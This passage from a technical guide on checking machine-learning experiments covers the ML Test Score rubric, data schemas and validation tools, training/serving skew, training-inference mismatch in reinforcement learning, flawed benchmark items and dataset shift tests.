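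Even a much more careful agent could not score highly. If it automated all 12 tests that apply as written, its score could not exceed 1, because only one of those tests covers monitoring. Adding the nine changed tests would bring the number of usable monitoring tests to four and the maximum score to 4. A full point also requires a system that runs the test repeatedly, so a one-time experiment can arguably earn only half points, which lowers the maximum to 2. An agent that ran hundreds of experiments could attach the same automatic checks to each one and would have a better case for full points.

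Individual tests are more useful here than the total. The modified skew test would compare the two evaluation configurations and find the different token limits. Grading a sample of the baseline's responses by hand would probably also expose the fault. With 40 empty answers among 1,000, a random sample of 50 has about an 88% chance of containing at least one.

### Equal weights and the minimum

Breck and colleagues gave all tests the same weight because they expected priorities to differ between teams. They made the final score the lowest of the four group sums because they consider all four groups important and wanted teams to work on each. Implementing a test raises the final score only if its group alone has the lowest sum, so their statement that implementing any test will raise the score is true only of the group's sum.

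Equal weights are hard to defend as a measure of risk. The skew test, which Breck and colleagues describe as perhaps the most important of all, counts the same as a test of how quickly a team can add features. A team that automates the other six monitoring tests but omits the skew test still gets 6 out of 7 points in that group.

*Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023) examined how much individual practices contribute to the quality of machine learning systems at the travel company Booking.com. The researchers divided quality into 29 aspects, and practitioners rated from 0 to 4 how much each practice helps with each aspect. By these ratings, the 28 tests in Breck and colleagues' rubric together cover 17 of the 29 aspects. The researchers then combined the tests with other published and internal practices and removed duplicates, which left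 101. An algorithm selected 24 that covered 96% of the aspects, as many as all 101 did. Only five of the 24 came from the rubric, and two of those, on model age and computing performance, do not apply to a one-off experiment.

These results suggest that the tests overlap and differ in value. But the results are based on expert opinion, and only two of the people who rated the practices were from outside the company. The calculation also treats all 29 aspects as equally important, which raises the same problem as giving every test equal weight.

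The alternative to a minimum is an average, which Booking.com later adopted. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, assign each aspect of a system a gap g of 0 (none), 1 (small) or 2 (large). For N aspects, the quality score, leaving rounding aside, is

Q = 100 × (1 − Σg / 2N)

With 25 aspects, a system with no monitoring but no other gaps would score 100 × (1 − 2/50) = 96. Because an average hides a single serious gap like this, Booking.com adds maturity levels, each with its own minimum requirements.

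A release gate for a marketing chatbot gives some support to rules under which one bad result is enough to fail. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the gate, which approves a new version only if it passes on all five measures: task success, memory of earlier turns, response time, safety and citation of evidence. In 38 evaluation runs, the gate rejected two versions outright. Without the evidence measure, it would have approved both. This does not show whether the two versions would have harmed users.

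Even the minimum rule is too lenient for a research claim. It uses the lowest group score, but within a group, points for some tests can still make up for tests that weren't done. One unfair comparison can overturn a result no matter how many other checks the agent ran. The integrity audit in *Into the Unknown* was stricter, since failing any one question failed the whole submission.

### Systems outside the original scope

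Another objection is that Breck and colleagues wrote for continuously trained systems, not single experiments. They expect most of their advice to hold for models trained less often, but even at Google, teams that worked only with images or sound felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. A low score for an experiment is therefore weak evidence that its conclusion is false. The objection applies less to using the tests individually, since 21 of the 28 still have something to check in a single experiment.

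Castelli and colleagues report that practitioners at Booking.com also thought some requirements were unnecessary for a proof of concept and challenged others, such as the required test coverage, as arbitrary. The company narrowed the requirements and based the expected level on how much the business depends on the system, from level 1 for a proof of concept to level 5 for a critical product.

Later work has adapted the idea to language models. *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (Patel, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 65 blog posts, talks and similar sources published by 44 organisations. Some of its items have no counterpart among the 28 tests. One is that a team should retest all its prompts when it switches to a newer language model, because prompts written for the old model may not work with the new one. For pretrained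 models, Castelli and colleagues change the requirement that a system adapt to new conditions, so that the team keeps the evaluation data up to date instead of the training data.

Single readiness scores remain unstable for such systems. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports scores for applications that retrieve documents before answering. In one setting, on a set of scientific claims, three models scored 0.860, 0.847 and 0.837 with the same random seed. With a different seed, the top model's score fell to 0.818, a bigger change than the gap between the highest and lowest of the three original scores.

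Checklists for research code are shorter than the ML Test Score and mostly concern whether other people can run the code. The checklist in Papers with Code's *releasing research code* has five items: a list of the required software, training code, evaluation code, trained models, and a results table with the commands that produce it. It became part of the NeurIPS code submission process in 2020, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*. The agent in the invented example could satisfy all five items even though its comparison is unfair, because the commands would reproduce the same results.

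*More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) adds questions about automatic tests and fixed random seeds. It accepts that "no" can be a reasonable answer and warns that insisting too much on tests could lead researchers to withhold their code. *ML Testing*, a rubric for student projects in a TU Delft course, keeps more of the original structure by requiring at least one test from each of Breck and colleagues' four groups for the grade "good".

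### Evidence that higher scores mean fewer failures

To find out whether the ML Test Score predicts reliability, researchers would have to score many systems and then count their failures. Breck and colleagues instead adjusted the scale's bands using a number of Google's systems, and report that the results generally agreed with other qualitative impressions of those systems. Castelli and colleagues come somewhat closer. They found that old systems with low quality scores had lost business value, while systems with high scores had kept it, but they give no failure rates. Neglect could also explain both the low scores and the lost value, since a team that has abandoned a system neither tests nor improves it.

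Later work has compared checklists with some outcomes, but not with failures. Papers with Code found that repositories that meet more of the five items on its checklist tend to have more GitHub stars, a sign of popularity. *ProdPilot* (2026) estimates from 684 real deployments whether a software project will deploy successfully, but a program that deploys successfully can still give wrong answers.

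The largest comparison concerns code quality. In *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026) ran two automatic code checkers on 265,363 notebooks (documents that combine code and notes) from competitions on the website Kaggle. They then took the best notebook from each team, 45,443 in total, and compared the number of rule violations with the final score on hidden test data. Violations of general Python rules had almost no relation to the score. Violations of rules specific to machine learning and data analysis were associated with slightly worse scores, with a rank correlation of −0.132 on a scale from −1 to 1. They account for less than 2% of the variation in rank (0.132 squared is 0.017). In research competitions the correlation was −0.193.

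Mignard and colleagues still found the relation when they looked at experts and non-experts separately, but they do not claim that the violations caused the lower scores. A large share of the violations also came from one rule, which requires the programmer to state the type of each column when loading a table. 87% of the notebooks broke it. Competition scores also measure how well a model predicts, whereas the invented agent's error was in comparing two models.

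*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) comes closer to the test that the rubric needs. It reports attempts to reproduce 255 papers and relates success to about 25 features of each paper. Some features predicted success, but others that the researchers had expected to matter did not. Reproducing a sample of agents' experiments and comparing the outcomes with the experiments' results on the 21 usable tests would show which tests deserve more weight.

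## Schemas: written expectations about data

The data group of the ML Test Score begins with a schema, a written list of rules that the data should follow. A program checks new data against the schema and reports every violation as an anomaly. Most rules fall into five types. The examples in the table come from data for predicting clicks on advertisements.

| Constraint | What it limits | Example |
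|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of value | The hour is an integer |
| Presence | The smallest share of rows that must contain the field | At least 95% of rows contain a language |
| Number of values | How many values one row may hold in the field | A page has between one and five topics |
| Domain | The list of permitted values | The language is English, German or French |
| Range | The lowest and highest permitted number | The hour lies between 0 and 23 |

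In a batch of 10,000 rows, the presence rule in the table fails if more than 500 rows lack a language. A schema can also limit the skew between training and serving data, or the distance between the distributions of two successive batches. Checking either of these limits requires a second dataset. The five constraints in the table require only the data under test, so a one-off experiment can use them.

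### Google's validation system

Zinkevich and colleagues describe a validation system that hundreds of Google's product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. Google has since released it as an open-source library, TensorFlow Data Validation. The system first computes statistics for each field, such as how many rows contain it, its lowest and highest values, and the distinct values of a text field, then infers an initial schema from them. If the sample contains only pages in English, German and French, the schema lists those three as the allowed values for the language field.

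An engineer then edits this draft, because the sample may lack some legitimate values and may already contain errors. From then on, the system computes the same statistics for each new batch and compares them with the schema. An anomaly can mean that the data are wrong or that the schema is out of date. According to the library's announcement (TensorFlow, 2018), developers can fix the data, or update the schema if the change is a natural one, such as a new valid value.

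The engineer's edits matter most when a wrong value looks like a normal one. Zinkevich and colleagues give an example based on a real outage. A change to the serving code made a call to another system fail, and the failed call returned −1, which the code stored as a feature's value. Nothing crashed, because the feature was an integer and so is −1. The model kept making predictions, but they were less accurate for the affected requests. Those requests entered the logs and became training data for the next model.

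A type constraint can't catch this fault. A range starting at 0 would, but whoever sets it has to know that the feature is never negative. If the system infers the range from a batch that already contains the error, the range starts at −1. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) calls a placeholder like −1 a disguised missing value. Its other examples are a customer named John Doe and a birth date of 1 January 1900.

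Engineers can also use the schema to test the training code. The system generates random rows that satisfy every constraint and runs a few training steps on them. Suppose the code takes the logarithm of a feature, but the schema doesn't require that feature to be positive. The random data will eventually include a zero or a negative number, and the calculation will fail, exposing an assumption that the real data may not violate until months later. The engineer then has to add the missing constraint or change the code.

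A test of this kind has to run the code repeatedly on artificial data. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) point out in *PrismaDV* that this is often impractical in industry, because a program may send emails to customers or trigger actions in other systems. An experiment's training code rarely has such side effects, so the test suits research rather well. However, it only detects visible failures, so it passes if the code turns an impossible value into an ordinary-looking number and training continues.

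Zinkevich and colleagues also report how often the checks found anomalies in more than 700 pipelines over 30 days. The most common anomaly was a column that the schema did not list, which occurred in 10% of the pipelines. Unexpected values in a categorical field and columns missing from the data each occurred in 6%, and wrong data types occurred in under 1%. The anomaly later went away in 65% of the cases with an unlisted column, 53% of those with a missing column, and all of those with a wrong type.

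These figures show that the alerts were usually temporary, but not why. An alert could stop because an engineer repaired the data, someone relaxed the schema, or another team happened to restore the missing column. The figures also leave out faults that the schema did not cover. The training-code test ran more than 80,000 times in one month, and about 4,800 runs (6%) failed. Each failure meant that the code made a wrong assumption about the data or that the schema was incomplete.

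### Deequ and Great Expectations

In Amazon's open-source library Deequ, engineers write constraints as code rather than in a separate schema file. The library's designers call these checks unit tests for data. *Deequ*, a 2018 paper by Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, illustrates them with a model that predicts clicks on film trailers. One constraint requires every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds. It catches a change of unit from seconds to milliseconds, or a program that fills in missing durations with 0. Another permits only genres that occurred in the training data.

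Deequ's constraints can apply to a subset of the rows. For example, an engineer can require that a field be at least 99% complete in rows where another field exceeds 10. When nobody knows what threshold to set, Deequ can derive one from earlier measurements of the same data, but a one-off experiment has no earlier measurements to use.

Great Expectations, a widely used open-source Python tool, uses the term "expectations" for its constraints. Many of them test text against a pattern. Glock and colleagues give the example of Austrian postal codes, which should have four digits but often have a country letter in front. A rule that forbids "A-" followed by digits catches "A-1220" and "A-4020" but misses "A6020", which has no hyphen. Requiring exactly four digits would catch all three. Describing the valid form is usually safer than listing the errors seen so far.

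The three tools differ in how much of the first draft they supply. TensorFlow Data Validation infers a schema and Deequ suggests constraints from a statistical profile of the data. According to Chen and colleagues, the open-source version of Great Expectations does not generate expectations automatically, although the company behind it has announced an AI feature for its cloud service. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) calls language model support for such tools promising but not yet fully developed.

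### How well automatic constraints work

Chen and colleagues measured how well constraints work when nobody edits them. They used five datasets and 60 programs that process them, and made 25 corrupted versions of each dataset. They counted a version as faulty for a program if the program crashed on it or the data violated one of the program's assumptions, and as safe otherwise. Of the 1,500 combinations of program and corrupted dataset, 827 were safe and 673 were faulty.

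PrismaDV uses a language model to read both a program and a sample of its data. It finds the columns that the program uses, works out what the code assumes about them and writes those assumptions as constraints. In a hypothetical booking system, for example, the code may need an email address for every completed booking but not for the others. A tool that looks only at the data can easily miss this requirement. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) presents a demonstration of the system in which an engineer can trace each constraint back to the lines of code behind it.

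The precision and recall in the table are for detecting faulty cases, and both follow from the published counts.

| Source of the constraints | False alarms (of 827) | Faults caught (of 673) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 560 | 45% | 83% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 | 456 | 49% | 68% |
| GPT-5, one prompt with two examples | 636 | 614 | 49% | 91% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 368 | 77% | 55% |

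Rejecting every case would have a precision of 45%, because 673 of the 1,500 cases were faulty. Deequ's automatic suggestions did no better. But the test disadvantages tools that examine only the data, since even the safe cases contained real corruption. Many of Deequ's false alarms were probably correct reports of damage that didn't affect the program. Engineers also normally edit the suggestions before using them.

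PrismaDV raised far fewer false alarms but missed 305 of the 673 faults. Which result is better depends on how much work a false alarm causes. In a daily pipeline, an engineer can be called in at the weekend to deal with one. In a single experiment, checking the rows in question may take only a few minutes, so a higher rate of false alarms is tolerable. PrismaDV's own designers made the comparison, a language model helped write the 60 programs, and GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models or real pipelines.

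Glock and colleagues instead had the language model start from a row already known to be faulty. They asked three open-weight models to write rules for Great Expectations and discarded those that did not run or did not catch the error in the original row. On average, 93% of the rules from the best model ran, compared with 61% from the weakest. The mean F1 score for finding the original error was 0.66. It ranged from 0.4 for contradictions between fields, such as a postal code that belongs to a different city, to 0.87 for fields with extra text, such as a postal code followed by a district name.

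Telling the models which column was wrong and what type of error it contained raised their F1 score by an average of 0.33. A person who has noticed a fault can therefore get a usable rule from a model fairly easily, but noticing the fault is harder. In four of the five datasets, the rules that raised no false alarms on separate test data still found at least half of the faulty rows.

Earlier results were also favourable. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) compared rules written by a language model with eight other error detectors on ten datasets. The model's rules had the highest F1 score on nine, but their scores ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. Good average performance is little help to a researcher who has one dataset and doesn't know where in that range the rules will score on it.

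### A schema for the invented experiment

The results file of the invented experiment has 2,000 rows, one for each answer from each model. A short schema for this file could look like this:

| Field | Type | Presence | Further constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question number | Integer | Every row | 1 to 1,000, each number once per method |
| Method | Text | Every row | "baseline" or "new" |
| Extracted answer | Text | Every row | At least one character |
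| Mark | Integer | Every row | 0 or 1 |

The file satisfies every constraint except the minimum answer length, which 40 rows violate. Inspecting them shows that all 40 belong to the baseline, a strong hint that the two evaluations differed. The schema does not show whether the token limit was the cause or which method is better.

The minimum length is essential because an empty piece of text is still a value of the correct type, so it would pass the presence constraint. A tolerance for empty answers can also miss the problem if it is applied only to the whole file. If the agent permits up to 3% empty answers, since models sometimes fail to answer, the file passes because only 2% of its rows are empty. The same rule fails when it is applied to each method separately, because 4% of the baseline's answers are empty.

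A schema inferred from the faulty file would accept all 2,000 rows, because the shortest answer in the file is empty and the inferred minimum length would be zero. PrismaDV has a similar limitation because it treats the sample data as sound and discards any constraint that they violate. If this file were the sample, it would discard the one rule that exposes the error. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude made the same kind of mistake when it took its list of expected runs from the launch program that had left some out.

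The schema therefore has to come from another source, such as the experiment's plan or the results file of an earlier, trusted evaluation, and it should be final before the run. After an alarm, the agent can evaluate the baseline again with a longer limit or change the schema to permit empty answers. Either makes the check pass, but only the new evaluation repairs the comparison. A reviewer can tell which one the agent did if its records include every change to the schema.

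### Wrong labels and broken test items

A schema describes the form of a value, so it cannot show whether the value is true. If an answer key lists 17 where the correct answer is 19, the error passes the check because both are integers in the permitted range. A schema can also miss a click recorded for the wrong person, or a test question that leaves out information needed to answer it. Recent audits of well-known benchmarks show that such errors can be common even in data that experts have checked.

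FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem specifies the type of its answer, often an integer, so a program can easily check the form of the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, changed 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350.

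An error can go unnoticed for some time even in a public problem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first example problem on Epoch AI's website contained a meaningless formula, which apparently nobody had pointed out before. The problem's author confirmed the error but thought that calling the whole problem meaningless went too far.

In coding benchmarks, the faults are often in the tests that decide whether an answer is correct. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real projects, and three experts reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Because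 OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, the 59.4% does not apply to all 500, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentioned, so solutions using any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

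If tests like these rejected every solution, they would lower all scores and make differences between models look smaller. With 30% of the tasks impossible to pass, a true gap of 5 points on the sound tasks would appear as 3.5. But in practice a broken task can favour one model over another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, which the model recalled from the project's release notes. A model that remembers the published fix can pass a test that a more capable model without that memory fails.

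OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which turned out to have similar faults. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's review of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task classed 249 as broken. Some of the faults helped the models, because the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

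The two counts, 27% and 34% of the benchmark, show that even careful reviewers disagree about what makes a task broken. The true number could be higher than either, since no one reviewed in detail the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and noted that these audits have become much easier, because current models can inspect tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be too expensive.

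## Skew: two code paths that should agree

Training/serving skew is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it receives in use, where the two should agree. A schema check can miss it, because two programs can follow the same written rules and still give different values for the same field. In the click data, one program might record the hour of a page view in local time and another in universal time. Both hours lie between 0 and 23, so both satisfy the schema. If the first program prepares the training data and the second prepares live requests, the model learns when people click in local time but receives hours in universal time.

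Drift is a change in the data over time, which may reflect a real change in the world. If more people visit the site in December, the data drift even though every program works correctly. Skew exists at a single moment, when two programs process the same page view and get different results. In that case, at least one of them is wrong or they use different definitions.

### Three kinds of skew

Zinkevich and colleagues distinguish feature skew, distribution skew and scoring/serving skew. Feature skew occurs when the same example has different feature values in training and serving. This can happen when a programmer adds a feature to the training code but forgets to add it to the serving code.

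A less obvious cause of feature skew is time travel, in which a training feature contains information from after the moment of prediction. Suppose one feature is the number of clicks an advertisement has received, which the program looks up in a database. The count is 120 when the page loads, but 150 when the training program looks it up a day later. The 30 extra clicks may include the click the model has to predict, which would leak the label into the feature. The held-out rows usually come from the same late lookup, so the test score is too high and the fault appears only in live use.

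With distribution skew, the values for each example may agree, but the mix of examples differs. Companies often train on a sample of their logs because the full logs are too large, and a faulty sampling program might drop most visitors who use a phone.

Scoring/serving skew occurs when the model scores more items than users see. A video site may score 100 videos and show the ten it ranks highest. Clicks on those ten become the next day's training data, while the other 90 get no labels. If the model wrongly ranks a good video 50th, users can't click on it, so the new data won't correct the mistake.

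### Joining the two sides

Engineers look for feature skew with a key-join, which matches two records of the same example by a shared identifier:

1. The live server saves the feature values for a sample of requests, each with an identifier.
2. The training pipeline computes the features for the same requests in its usual way.
3. A program matches the two records of each request by identifier.
4. It compares them feature by feature, allowing a small tolerance for decimal numbers.
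5. It counts how many requests differ in each feature, and how many differ in at least one.

The pattern of differences often points to the cause. An invented comparison of 10,000 requests might look like this:

| Feature | Requests that differ | Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 10,000 | Training is always one hour ahead | Different time zones |
| Clicks so far | 8,200 | The training value is always higher | Time travel |
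| Language | 300 | The value is missing only in serving | A failed call in the serving code |
| Product | 0 | – | – |

A key-join can find faults that a comparison of distributions misses. If one program sorts a column separately from the rest of the table, values end up in the wrong rows, but the column's distribution stays the same. However, a key-join cannot reveal distribution skew if it covers only the examples that both sides contain.

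Zinkevich and colleagues describe a Google Play model that recommends apps on the store's main page. The team compared the serving logs with the training data and found a few features that were always missing from the logs but always present in the training data, so the model had learned to use information that it never received in service. In a controlled online experiment, removing this skew raised the rate of app installs from the main page by 2%, which is good evidence that the skew did harm. But this is one success that the system's own designers chose to report. It does not show how often such comparisons find a problem, especially as few of the Google teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed ran them.

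### The same fault in research code

A one-off experiment has its own pairs of code paths that should agree.

| Pair | What should agree | Example of skew |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | Preprocessing | Only the training code converts text to lower case |
| Training and evaluation | Prompt template, the fixed text around each question | The evaluation omits an instruction used in training |
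| Training and evaluation | Tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens | The two programs load different versions |
| Baseline and new method | Output limit | One model has less room to finish its answer |

Changing the output limit alone can move a score by more than the gain an experiment claims. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a small reasoning model scored 22.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 29.9% with about 32,000. On AMC 2023, another competition, the same change raised its score from 50.4% to 62.4%. With the limit held fixed, changing the format in which the computer stored numbers moved the scores by at most 2.5 points.

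The simplest check is to list in advance the settings that are allowed to differ, then compare the two configurations line by line against that list. The comparison should use the settings the programs ran with, because a default value may not appear in either file. A key-join on the question number is also possible, but it should compare the prompts and settings rather than the answers, since two different models need not give the same answers.

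The two evaluation configurations in the invented experiment should differ only in the model and its training method, so a line-by-line comparison would expose the unequal token limits before the agent ran the models.

Researchers also create two paths when they rewrite code to make it faster. Breck and colleagues recommend checking that the old and new feature code produce identical trained models. This check only works if training is deterministic, but comparing the features directly avoids that requirement.

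### Reinforcement learning with two programs

Skew is a current and well-measured problem in reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in good responses and lowers the probability of those in bad ones. For speed, most systems generate the responses with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute the updates with a separate trainer. Both programs load the same parameters, so they should assign the same probability to each token.

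In practice, the two code paths disagree. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with a common trainer on a 32-billion-parameter model and found some tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave a probability of 0. The training method assumes that the responses come from the model it is updating, but in effect they come from a slightly different one.

Researchers can measure this gap with a key-join in which the response and the position within it identify each token. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, about 20 million tokens in all. They then had the trainer compute its own probability for every one of those tokens. If r is the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, their measure is the average over all tokens of

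r − 1 − ln(r)

This average estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A token contributes 0 if the two programs agree, about 0.31 if the trainer's probability is twice the engine's, and about 0.19 if it is half. No contribution is negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

The result was 0.00064 for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured a similar 0.0008 for unmodified vLLM in a different set-up. Ma and colleagues found 0.0015 for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts. A router in each layer picks a few experts for each token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The routers in the two programs picked different experts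 about 10% of the time, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

Even when the average is this small, a few tokens can have large errors. The average would be 0.0015 if the trainer's probability were double the engine's for one token in 200 and identical for the rest. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

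To isolate the effect of these differences, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In a run with a mixture-of-experts model and vLLM, the reward on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. The same run with VeXact reached 0.534. Smaller dense models also did better with VeXact, including in repeats with two other random seeds, although almost all the tasks were mathematical. A researcher comparing two training methods could easily mistake a collapse like this for a weakness of one of them.

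A common warning signal, the estimated KL divergence between the updated model and its previous version, did not reveal the problem. In a dense model's run with vLLM, the reward began to fall within the first 700 steps, while the KL estimate stayed close to that of the VeXact run. The trainer had computed both sides of the estimate, so the estimate could not show a disagreement between the trainer and the engine.

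### Remedies for the mismatch

| Remedy | How it works | Effect and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (Yao and colleagues) | The trainer multiplies each token's update by r, up to a fixed cap | Prolongs stable training, but can add about 25% to its cost |
| FP16 (Qi and colleagues) | Both programs use a number format with finer steps than the usual BF16 | Greatly reduces the gap, but has a narrower range and needs extra scaling |
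| Routing replay (Ma and colleagues) | The trainer reuses the engine's choice of experts | Halves the measured gap to 0.00075 and slows training by 3.45% |
| Matching calculations (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*) | Both programs run the same operations in the same order | Removes the gap, but generates text more slowly |

Importance sampling corrects the updates, but the two programs still compute different probabilities. Qi and colleagues point out that the finished model is therefore still tuned to the trainer's probabilities, although users will run it on an inference engine. They consider the number format the root cause. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) only partly supports this. In its mixture-of-experts measurements, rounding explains the many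 small gaps, while routing differences between the two programs make the rare large ones much worse.

Engineers have adopted routing replay, but not everywhere. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important stability change specific to mixture-of-experts models. The training framework described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) offers it as an option and enables it in several standard recipes, but not in the reference run for one large model, GLM-5.2. Routing replay does nothing for dense models, which have no routers.

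The right remedy also depends on the source of the gap. To save time, some systems let the engine keep generating with old parameters while the trainer moves on, which adds a second difference to the numerical one. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by computing a third probability, the trainer's with the old parameters. If q is the engine's probability, then

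ln(p_new) − ln(q) = [ln(p_new) − ln(p_old)] + [ln(p_old) − ln(q)]

The first bracket is the effect of the old parameters, and the second is the numerical difference. If q = 0.50, p_old = 0.48 and p_new = 0.30, the total of −0.51 splits into −0.47 and −0.04, so nearly all of the total comes from the old parameters.

Li and colleagues tested a correction called score centering, which subtracts the engine's average update at each position, in short training runs on arithmetic puzzles. When the engine used coarse 8-bit numbers, training with score centering reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as training with neither coarse numbers nor old parameters. When the engine used old parameters instead, score centering alone reached only 12.2%, and combining it with importance sampling reached 32.0%. The model was small and the runs lasted 40 steps, so the figures may not hold at larger scale. The method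 of changing one thing at a time applies to any kind of skew.

Choosing an alarm threshold for r is also difficult. Yu and colleagues show that if the trainer's odds for a token are twice the engine's, then r = 1 + (1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability. For p = 0.5, r is 1.5, but for p = 0.99 it is only 1.01. A fixed limit on r therefore mostly flags tokens the model was uncertain about. Yu and colleagues let the limit depend on p instead. For researchers who only want to monitor the gap, Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch*, a documentation page for a training framework, describes a setting that logs the measurements without changing the training.

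### Faulty servers for Claude

Two paths can also disagree after training. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of hardware and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that made the quality differ in August and September 2025.

The first bug, on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A faulty configuration on 25 August sometimes made very unsuitable tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. New code for selecting tokens then exposed a compiler bug that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. An older workaround had hidden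 this bug until engineers removed the workaround.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. The company says this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the evaluations were too noisy. The explanation about noise is plausible given the size of the first bug. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a test score can fall by at most 0.8 points, while a score of 71% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

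Sending the same prompts to two groups of servers and comparing the token probabilities would be a more direct test. Even that could miss the compiler bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and could affect a prompt on one attempt but not the next. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. Researchers who used the affected models could have tested a baseline before a bug appeared and a new method after it, even if their own configurations were identical.

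### When the join is impossible

A key-join needs saved values from both code paths and an identifier to match them. Yao and colleagues had to modify vLLM because the version they used did not return the probabilities it had actually sampled from. Token position can also fail as an identifier. Li and colleagues note that converting tokens to text and back may produce different tokens, so that position 50 no longer refers to the same token in both programs. Passing the original token numbers to the trainer avoids this.

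Privacy rules can also prevent a comparison. Anthropic's controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not reported as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

In other cases there is no second path to compare, as when one faulty function prepares both the training and the test data. A fixed research dataset also has no second path for detecting time travel, because no live server recorded what was known at the time. If the data include the time each value became available, a researcher can still check that it was before the prediction. If an agent copies a baseline's score from a paper published without outputs or settings, it has only that score to compare against, which is not enough to find the cause of a difference.

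## Dataset shift: statistical tests and distances

Dataset shift is a difference between the probability distributions from which two datasets come. A researcher can check for it by comparing how often each value occurs in the two datasets. This works even when the datasets contain different examples, as training and test sets do, whereas a key-join needs two records of the same example. Two random samples from the same distribution also differ slightly, so the check has to distinguish a difference between the distributions from chance variation.

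### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be the features of an example and Y its label. Their joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

The three kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example from the click data |
|---|---|---|---|
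| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | More visitors use a phone, but phone users click as often as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Clicks become twice as common, but the mix of people who click is the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | The same visitors arrive, but a new page layout makes them click less |

Real shifts often combine these types. A test that uses only features cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of features hasn't changed. It can often detect a label shift, because if people who click have different features from people who don't, a change in the share of clicks also changes the distribution of features.

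### Six ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature. If F(x) and G(x) are the shares of the two samples at or below the value x, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

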